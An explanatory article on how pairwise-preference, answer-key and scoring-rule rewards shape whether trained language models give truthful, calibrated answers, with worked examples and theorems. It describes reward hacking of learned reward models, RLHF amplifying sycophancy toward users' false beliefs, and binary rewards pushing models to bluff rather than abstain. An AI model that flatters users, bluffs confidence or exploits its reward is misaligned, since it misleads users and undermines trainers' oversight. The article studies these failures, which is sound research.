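# When pairwise preferences are the wrong training signal for truthful AI answers

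## Three ways to reward an answer, and what it means to be calibrated

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. A developer who wants true answers, with a fair indication of how far to trust them, needs a reward that favors such answers. The three main options are to have people or other models pick the better of two answers, to have a program check an answer against a key, or to use a formula to score the confidence that the model states along with its answer.

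Suppose we ask a model what year economists first received the Nobel Memorial Prize. The answer is 1969, but 1968 is a natural mistake because Sweden's central bank founded the prize that year. The model assigns a probability of 60% to 1969 and 40% to 1968, and we sample two replies. One gives 1968 with a stated confidence of 95% and adds a sentence about the bank's 300th anniversary. The other gives 1969 with a stated confidence of about 60%.

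A rater sees both replies and picks one. If the rater knows the date or looks it up, the second reply probably wins. Otherwise, the rater may prefer the first for its detail and assurance. Either way, the dataset records only which reply won, not whether it was right. The answer key gives 0 to the first reply and 1 to the second, and the second would have earned the same 1 if it had claimed to be certain. The third signal, the Brier score, is the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first reply scores (0.95 − 0)², or about 0.90, and the second scores (0.60 − 1)², or 0.16. Lower is better, so a developer training on the Brier score uses its negative as the reward. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best score on average.

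### From comparisons to a trained model

Reward models built from comparisons come from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They used 900 of these answers, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a scoring formula.

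OpenAI applied the method to general text instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full pipeline, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so nine replies yield 36 pairs.

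The next step turns the pairs into numbers. A reward model is a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. The developers fit it under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training fits the scores to make the raters' choices likely, by minimizing −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) averaged over the pairs. A pair contributes about 0.05 to this loss if the winner is 3 points ahead and about 3.05 if it is 3 points behind,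 so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt would not change any predicted choice, so the scores have no natural zero and no level that means "correct". Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers average 0.

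Finally the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, trains to score well. It does so under a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, π is the policy's probability for that reply, and π_ref is the starting model's. If the starting model gave a reply 1% of the time and the policy now gives it 10% of the time, the penalty for that reply is β times log 10, or about 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's replies, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for replies like those it was fitted on, and a policy that moves far from the starting model can produce bad replies that score well. Ouyang and colleagues ran this optimization with proximal policy optimization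 (PPO).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). The best policy under that objective determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO can express the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities and train the policy directly on the pairs.

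Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, because people could give consistent comparisons much more easily. They also tested both formats with a simulated judge that knew the true reward. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. This evidence only partly supports comparisons, and it comes from tasks quite unlike answering factual questions.

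The other reason is that many requests have no correct answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one, but neither is correct. Lambert adds that judging is far easier than generating, so people can often recognize a better reply that they could never have written. Requests of this kind made up most of early commercial use. Ouyang and colleagues counted about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. A company building a general assistant needed a training signal that covered the open-ended requests, and it was convenient to use the same signal for everything else.

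### Checking against a key

When an answer key exists, a developer can drop the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective is the same as above, including the drift penalty, except that a checking function replaces the learned score. The function gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set held 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions whose constraints a program can test. For the grade-school problems, the checker extracts the last number in the reply and compares it with the answer key.

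The approach isn't limited to arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists code tested with unit tests, formal proofs that a proof checker can verify, factual questions that can be looked up in a database, and games with a winner. The reward doesn't have to be binary either. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines the verifier's output as a whole number from 0 to some maximum, which allows partial credit.

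Most such systems, according to the same survey, use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Any reinforcement learning method has to decide whether a given reward is good or bad *for that question*, since a right answer to an easy question is no achievement. PPO trains another network, often as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's average as the yardstick:

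advantage of answer i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a model that is 60% sure of its answer is asked the Nobel question 16 times, it might answer 1969 ten times and 1968 six times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, uses groups of this size. With a reward of 1 for 1969, the correct answer, and 0 for 1968, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. If all 16 answers were right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question on that step.

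DeepSeek-AI used this method with a reward for correct answers and a few formatting rules. During training, the share of problems that its model solved at the first attempt on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, a problem known as reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the main advantage of verifiable rewards as having no reward-model error, so that the only possible failure is an answer that passes the check without being right.

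That list of failures is incomplete for anyone who cares about stated uncertainty. In the GRPO example, all ten replies that say 1969 receive +0.77, whether they say "certainly" or "perhaps". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 0/1 reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a confident correct answer. It also scores abstention (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know") the same as a wrong answer. A model can therefore only gain by guessing instead of abstaining, so the reward encourages bluffing even if the checker is flawless.

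### Who judges, and what the label records

Developers make two separate choices when they decide how to reward an answer. The first is the source of the judgement, which can be a person's approval, another model's verdict, or an outcome such as a match with an answer key. The second is the format of the label, which can be a choice between two replies or a score for a single reply. Contrasting "preferences" with "verification" conflates these choices, since any source can be combined with either format.

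| Source of the judgement | Recorded as a choice | Recorded as a score |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Contractors rank replies to one prompt (Ouyang and colleagues) | A rater gives one reply 4 out of 5 (Lambert) |
| A model | A language model picks the better of two replies (*DeepSeek-R1*) | A reward model grades one reply for safety (*DeepSeek-R1*) |
| An outcome | A correct solution counts as preferred to an incorrect one (Lambert) | A checker gives 10 or 0 (*Tulu 3*), or a Brier score grades the stated confidence (Damani and colleagues) |

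DeepSeek-AI's model learned from several of these at once. Answer checks covered mathematics, code and logic. For general helpfulness, the company built 66,000 pairs without human comparisons. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the replies randomized, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. This turned graded judgements into simple choices between two replies. For safety, the company labelled replies to 106,000 prompts one at a time as safe or unsafe. *Tulu 3* also took its preference labels from a language model, GPT-4o, so human feedback is now only one source of preference data.

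GRPO also compares answers, which can cause confusion, but it compares them by rewards that have already been assigned, so nobody is asked which of the 16 answers is nicer. The rewards can come from any source. In *DeepSeekMath*, they came from a learned reward model.

Separating source from format helps diagnose a model's failures. If a model trained on human comparisons is overconfident, the raters may have preferred confident answers, or the labels may not have been able to express degrees of confidence. Replacing the comparisons with an answer key changes both source and format, so even a large improvement would not show which caused the problem. The same applies to sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's claim or flattering the user where correction is called for. Raters who like agreement may favour it in comparisons, but they will probably also give it five out of five when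 scoring answers individually. A pair built from an answer key, with the true answer marked as preferred, does not have this bias, even though it is technically preference data.

The source of a label also includes the instructions given to the judge. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same people using the same format produced labels that meant different things.

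### Truthful, honest, calibrated

Discussions of language models use "honest" for several different properties, which *Truthful AI* (2021) clearly defines. A system is truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if what it believes is true. An honest system is therefore truthful if it is also undeluded, but one with false beliefs will say false things in good faith. A dishonest system can also tell the truth by accident.

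Honesty is harder to train or test than truthfulness, because nobody can directly observe what a model believes. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by asking a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treating a consistent answer as its belief. It then puts the same fact into a prompt that gives the model a motive to misstate it, such as writing on behalf of someone whom the truth would embarrass, and counts a lie if the model's statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). These models are now old and the correlations may not hold for current ones, but they still show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

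An answer key rewards a true answer whether or not the model believes it. A rater can reward only what they can see, which excludes the model's belief and often whether the answer is true. A proper scoring rule comes closest to rewarding honesty, because misreporting a belief lowers the model's score on average, even though the rule does not detect the misreporting.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 1,000 very hard questions with 30% confidence each time and gets 300 right is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong on 700 questions.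 A second model that gets 900 out of 1,000 right but always states 60% confidence is far more accurate but badly calibrated, and a user who trusted its numbers would double-check hundreds of correct answers. Calibration also differs from honesty, since a model that sincerely reports 95% confidence but is right half the time is honest but badly calibrated.

A model's confidence can be inferred from the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, from its verbalized confidence, which it states in the answer as a number or in words, or from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these can disagree, with token probabilities well calibrated and verbalized confidence badly calibrated, or the reverse. Chatbot users see only the text, so verbalized confidence is the kind that matters to them.

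### Measuring calibration on ten answers

Three measures recur in the research. All of them need a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for every answer.

Say a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It states 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Accuracy is 80% in the 90% bin and 40% in the 60% bin, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

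The Brier score is calculated for each answer separately, without grouping. The four right answers at 90% contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81, for a subtotal of 0.85. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each, for a subtotal of 1.40. Dividing the total of 2.25 by ten gives 0.225.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong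 one.

Now leave the answers alone and change only the confidence that the model states:

| Confidence on the first five / last five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% (as above) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% / 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Correcting the overconfidence, as in the second row, improves both ECE and the Brier score. AUROC does not change, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. In the third row, the model states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence no longer helps distinguish good answers from bad ones, and its Brier score is worse than that of the overconfident model in the first row. If a paper reports only a fall in ECE, its model may have learned to state the same confidence for every answer.

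Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the analyst draws the bins, since an overconfident group and an underconfident one in the same bin cancel out. Damani and colleagues use ten bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice. The Brier score doesn't use bins, but it mixes calibration with question difficulty, so it allows fair comparisons only between models tested on the same questions.

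All three methods need a judgment of whether each answer is correct. This is usually available for short factual questions, mathematics and code. For long replies with several claims, or requests with many acceptable answers, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard the definition of both "correct" and "confidence" as an open research problem. These are largely the requests for which developers turned to pairwise comparisons.

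## Theory: what a choice between two answers records

Developers also use comparisons to train models on questions with known correct answers, where it matters how much a choice between two answers can record about truth and confidence.

### A proper score for raters' choices

The loss that fits a reward model to comparisons is itself a proper scoring rule. Before each label arrives, the reward model makes what amounts to a forecast. It gives a probability q = σ(r_A − r_B) that the rater will pick reply A. The loss is −log q if the rater picks A and −log(1 − q) if the rater picks B, a formula that statisticians call the log score. If raters actually pick A with probability p, the average loss is

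−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and this is lowest when q equals p. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the detailed reply that dates the first Nobel Memorial Prize in economics to 1968. A reward model that forecasts 60% has an average loss of 0.673. A forecast of 50% would cost 0.693 and a forecast of 90% would cost 0.984. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, note that the loss is proper in DPO as well.

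Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, over a whole dataset, the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the real choice probabilities and the predicted ones. If some set of scores can reproduce the real probabilities, training therefore recovers them exactly, given enough data and a flexible enough reward model.

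The resulting reward model gives calibrated predictions of raters' choices. In the Nobel example, it scores the 1968 reply log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the 1969 reply, which correctly predicts that raters will choose the 1968 reply 60% of the time, even though the first prize was awarded in 1969. Another million labels from the same raters would make the estimate of this gap more precise, but would not make the model any more likely to favor the correct reply.

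If the labels come from an answer key instead, the same formula is proper for a different event, that A is the correct answer of the two. Pukdee and colleagues describe one way to build such data so that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, which is to draw each winner from a pool of good replies and each loser, independently, from a pool of bad ones. A reply's score is then the log of how many times more common it is in the good pool than in the bad one. So when a reward model scores popular answers above true ones, the fault lies with the judge. Comparisons also have problems that a perfect judge would not fix.

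### Scores without a zero

Suppose raters compare two replies to each of two questions, and one reply in each pair is better written. Both replies to the first question are correct, and both replies to the second are wrong. If 73% of raters prefer the better-written reply each time, the gap between the fitted scores is 1 for both questions, and the labels don't show which question had correct replies.

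When Bradley-Terry fits the labels, they determine the replies' scores except for the zero point. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of replies (A against B, B against C, C against A). It also proves that the only thing then undetermined is a constant added to every score.

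This isn't a problem for standard RLHF, because training only moves probability between replies to the same prompt. The missing zero point matters when someone needs to judge whether a reply is good enough in absolute terms, for instance when deciding whether to show the user any answer at all. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studies best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N replies and returns the one with the highest score. On a hard prompt all N may be bad, and the system then returns the least bad. In the paper's experiments, the number of unacceptable replies that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

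One proposed remedy is to let raters reject every reply. This "outside option" has a score of zero by definition, so each reply's score is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything, and a positive score means the reply is acceptable. A system that withheld replies scoring below a calibrated threshold had 70% fewer false acceptances than ordinary best-of-N. The extra label need not be hard to collect, since the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference already let raters mark that neither response was valid, although its creators dropped those examples when they cleaned the data.

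The new zero still depends on what raters find acceptable. Rho and Lee expect it to vary with the prompt, with raters tolerating errors less in a factual answer than in a creative one. But a rater who cannot spot a wrong date will find it acceptable.

The same gap in the data affects a model's own abstention, because raters judge "I don't know" as they would any other reply. If 80% of raters prefer a confident guess to "I don't know", the guess scores about 1.4 higher. Unless raters can tell good guesses from bad ones, the score is the same whether the guess has a 90% or a 20% chance of being right. A model should abstain when its chance of being right falls below a threshold that depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but the labels record neither the chance nor the harm. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't let raters abstain either, because the probabilities of picking A and picking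 B must add up to one. Zhou and colleagues develop a more general theory in which raters may decline to choose between replies they find incomparable.

### A contest settled by one outcome

The next example has no biased rater. A judge compares two reports on a single claim that has a 70% chance of being true. One report gives the honest probability, 0.7, and the other gives 1.0, or certainty. Once the outcome is known, the judge computes both Brier scores and picks the report with the lower score.

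| | Claim true (70% of cases) | Claim false (30% of cases) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Report of 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Judge picks | 1.0 | 0.7 | |

The honest report has the better average score but loses 70% of the comparisons, even though the scoring rule is proper and the judge makes no mistakes. The certain report wins those comparisons by only 0.09 and loses the rest by 0.51, but a pairwise choice records only which report won, not by how much.

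The same pattern holds for any two reports, not just pairs that include 1.0. The higher report wins whenever the claim is true, so if the claim has a 70% chance of being true, the higher report wins 70% of the time. If the candidates are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, the report of 1.0 wins 70% of its comparisons with the others, and the honest report of 0.7 wins 58%. For a claim with a 30% chance of being true, the report of 0 wins most often. A model trained on these choices learns to round its confidence to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

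Forecasting contests with a single prize have the same problem. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the one who believes 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a number above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Andrew Landgraf used this kind of strategy in a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results, which he won. He explained that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Lovén, Do and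 colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, treat such contests as part of a wider class of cases in which a stake attached to the report undermines the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule would otherwise provide.

One fix is to compare the models over many claims before picking a winner. If each claim has an independent 70% chance of being true, an honest model that always reports 0.7 beats one that always reports 1.0 when more than 15% of the claims turn out false. Its chance of winning is 30% with one claim, 85% with ten and 99% with fifty. Milder exaggeration takes more claims to expose. Against a model that always reports 0.8, the honest model wins only 78% of contests over fifty claims. The results must also be averaged across claims before a winner is picked. Fifty thousand contests with one claim each still favour the model that reports 1.0, and adding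 more such contests makes that outcome more certain.

The other fix is to record the margin. The honest report scores 0.09 worse than the report of 1.0 when the claim is true and 0.51 better when it is false. The average margin favours the honest report by 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.09, even though each margin comes from a single outcome.

Witkowski and colleagues keep a single winner by drawing lots. With two forecasters, each one's chance of the prize is one half plus half of her lead in Brier score. The honest report then wins 45.5% of the time when the claim is true and 75.5% when it is false, or 54.5% overall. This works because the chance of winning is linear in the margin, so a forecaster's overall chance of winning depends only on her average margin. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, likewise, the share of human raters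 who choose a reply reveals the average strength of their preferences only if the link between strength and choice is linear. The logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model is close to linear for small margins and flattens out for large ones. For a strict judge, who always picks the better reply, the chance of choosing a reply jumps from 0 to 1 when it becomes the better one.

When raters split 50/50 between two replies, they may all be indifferent, or half may know that one reply is false while the other half believe it. If each rater makes only one choice, the data are the same in both cases.

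### A spelling slip and a medical error

Margins also matter across prompts, because a model that improves on some questions often gets worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a pair of replies in which one has an obvious spelling error with a pair in which one gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly all raters would choose the better reply in each pair, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. In their main illustration, one model fixes the medical error, worth 100 units to the user, and its rival wins on two other prompts by 0.2 units each, so the rival is ahead two to one if only wins are counted.

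Their theorem generalizes the example by showing that no algorithm given only choices between replies can always find the most preferred model among those it could train. Bradley-Terry can get some information about preference strength from choice frequencies when many raters judge the same pair, since people waver more over close calls. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, which leaves no frequency to observe, so any estimate of strength has to come from how the reward model generalizes across similar pairs.

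They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, and prove that a reward fitted to these amounts selects the best model in the limit of unlimited data. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that money measures value on a constant scale. They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five raters, who reported that each judgement took about 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices. Some of that advantage is to be expected, since the second model had seen no amounts, but it suggests that the amounts are more than noise.

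### How training amplifies a bias

Once a reward model has learned from raters' choices, training a language model against it can turn a moderate bias among the raters into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens.

They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that don't, which for short can be called agreeing and correcting. The reward tilt on such a prompt is the average reward of the agreeing replies minus the average reward of the correcting ones. The policy that maximizes reward under the usual drift penalty is

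π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

where π_base is the starting model and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In this formula β stands for optimization pressure. It is the reciprocal of the penalty weight that the same letter denoted in the RLHF objective above, so a larger β lets the policy move further from the starting model.

Their central theorem follows in a few lines of algebra:

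agreement rate after training − agreement rate before = Cov(A, e^(β r)) / Z

Here A is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 for a correcting one, and the covariance is taken over replies from the starting model. If p is the starting rate of agreement, the right-hand side equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β r) over agreeing and correcting replies. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average exponentiated reward than correcting ones.

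Suppose 73% of raters prefer agreement to correction, and raters consider all agreeing replies equally good and all corrections equally good. The reward tilt is then log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Only reward differences matter, so we can set the reward of a correction to 0. If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, then at β = 1 we have m₁ = 2.72, m₀ = 1 and Z = 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52. Training raises the agreement rate by 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 0.24, to about 54%. At β = 2 the trained model agrees 76% of the time, and at β = 5 about 98%.

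The starting model's odds of agreeing are 3 to 7, and each unit of β multiplies them by the raters' odds, 73 to 27. This has the same effect as counting the raters' majority as evidence, and counting it several times when β is large. A 73% majority of raters can therefore produce a model that agrees 98% of the time.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never endorses the falsehood, so there is little to amplify. If the model agrees with the falsehood 1% of the time, the same tilt raises that to 2.7% at β = 1 and 6.9% at β = 2. Knowledge from pretraining therefore gives some protection, but less as β increases.

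When the pressure is weak, the exponential is nearly a straight line, so the change is about β times the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. Sycophancy therefore rises if the reward tilt is positive. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition.

They trace the tilt back to the labels with what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average over all such pairs. Only these mixed pairs matter, because comparisons between two agreeing replies, or between two corrections, don't show how raters favor one group over the other. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the statistic equals the reward tilt.

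Agreeing replies can win most comparisons against corrections and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose 80% of the agreeing replies are polished and beat a correction 73% of the time, while the other 20% are absurd and lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 59% of the mixed pairs, but its average log-odds are −0.12 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Very light training therefore reduces sycophancy, as the mean-gap condition predicts. Above a β of about 0.05, however, training increases it, because the policy can shift from absurd agreeing replies to polished ones. At β = 1, a model that started at 30% agreement ends at 48%. A slightly negative average is therefore weak evidence that heavy training won't make a model more sycophantic.

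The reversal can also favour truth. In a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while most corrections get 0 but a few get much more. If one correction in ten gets 5, the tilt is positive, at 0.5, and sycophancy rises at first as β increases. Once β passes about 0.3, the high-reward corrections outweigh this effect and agreement falls below its starting 30%, reaching 7% at β = 1.

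Best-of-N sampling obeys a similar theorem. The change in the agreement rate is N times the covariance between agreement and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the given reply. A larger N puts more weight on the highest-scoring replies. If every agreeing reply outscores every correction, the system returns an agreeing reply whenever the N draws include one. If 30% of the starting model's replies agree, that happens 51% of the time with two draws, 76% with four and 94% with eight. These figures would be the same if the reward gap were 0.01 instead of 1, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

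### When raters prefer the truth

The same formulas apply when raters favour the truth. If 73% of raters prefer the correction, the reward tilt is −1, and a model that agreed with the user 30% of the time agrees 14% of the time at β = 1 and 5% at β = 2. Even a 55% majority for the correction brings agreement down to 5%, though it takes a β of 10. Amplification in this case reduces the noise in honest judgements, and the trained model is more reliable than the typical rater.

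This is a serious defence of comparisons, because judging an answer is easier than producing one, particularly if the correction includes an explanation. It also has some empirical support. Shapira and colleagues measured a negative tilt on most of their prompts, and on those prompts best-of-N selection made replies less sycophantic.

Whether pairwise comparisons favour truthful answers depends on raters recognizing the truth and preferring it on each prompt. Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways this can fail. A rater may know that the user is wrong and still favour the reply that feels more supportive. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and so favour a reply that agrees with both of them. They conjecture that shared misconceptions are a bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, as happens when a company trains on its users' own ratings,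 and that independent raters would reduce the problem. Either way, the comparisons help least with popular misconceptions, which are what users most need corrected.

An answer key can be biased too, but Shapira and colleagues regard that as a different kind of failure. A checker that rewards a false answer has a fixable bug, whereas a reward model that favours agreement because raters do accurately reflects its data. They also derive an agreement penalty that would cancel the amplification without changing the rest of the reward.

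### When Bradley-Terry does not fit

Shapira and colleagues prove their theorems for an idealized pipeline with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give every reply its own score, and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum. The equality between the mixed-pair statistic and the reward tilt also requires the Bradley-Terry model to fit the raters' choices, which it often won't. Halpern and colleagues note that even if each rater is perfectly consistent, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

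Bradley-Terry can fail to fit even when majorities don't form a cycle, as in the single-outcome contest. There, a report of 0.8 beats 0.7 in 70% of contests, and 0.7 beats 0.6 in 70%. For Bradley-Terry to fit, 0.8 would have to beat 0.6 in about 84% of contests, but it wins only 70%.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores fits the raters' choices exactly, training settles on the closest set in KL divergence. Halpern and colleagues explain that this set ranks replies by Borda score, which is a reply's average win rate against rivals drawn from the same sample. The ranking can therefore depend on which rivals are in the sample. For example, a sample might contain a terse correct answer, a polished wrong one and a rambling correct one in equal numbers. Raters prefer the terse answer to the polished one 55% of the time and to the rambling one 60% of the time, but they prefer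 the polished answer to the rambling one 95% of the time. If a reply compared with itself counts as a tie, the polished wrong answer has a Borda score of 0.63 and the terse correct one has 0.55. The reward model therefore ranks the wrong answer first, even though raters chose the terse correct one more often when they compared the two directly.

If the rambling answer were left out of the sample, the terse one would rank first. If the sample instead included several paraphrases of the rambling answer, the polished answer's lead would grow. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular risk for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer, and they describe a loss that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. Some developers reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting, which changes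 the rule to counting majorities won. The terse answer would then rank first here, but all information about how close each vote was would be lost.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues bound how far a poor fit can lower the reward tilt below the mixed-pair statistic. If real and fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ and differ by ε on average, the tilt is at least the statistic minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With a statistic of 1, δ = 0.1 and an average error of 5 percentage points, the tilt must be at least 0.44. With an error of 10 points, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees a positive tilt. They also give an example with four replies in which the statistic is 0.32 and the fitted tilt is −0.07, so the reward model's bias is in the opposite direction to the raters'.

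Real reward models face a further limit because one network scores every reply with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. It shows that the fitted model can score one reply higher even when every rater prefers the other, because getting that pair right would make the model too inaccurate elsewhere. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are, but it means that even unanimous raters can't guarantee that the truth gets the higher reward.

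Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also survey, does without scores. It uses the choice probabilities directly to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This deals with cycles, because the policy can mix several replies when none of them beats all the others. It would not help the honest forecaster. In the single-outcome contest, the report of 1.0 beats every other report 70% of the time, so Nash learning would also produce that report.

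## Theory: rewards that make honest confidence pay

Scoring two reports shows how much better one is than the other, which a pairwise choice between them doesn't record. But under a badly chosen score, a dishonest report can still earn more than an honest one. The most common score for questions with an answer key gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing than by admitting it is unsure.

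### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under that reward, an answer's expected reward is its chance of being right, and "I don't know" earns 0. In the Nobel example, the expected reward is 0.6 for saying 1969, 0.4 for saying 1968 and 0 for abstaining. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, right about once in 365 tries, has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response to a right-or-wrong grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to which answers the grader accepts. The grader accepts at least one of finitely many candidate answers, so at least one candidate has a positive chance of earning the point.

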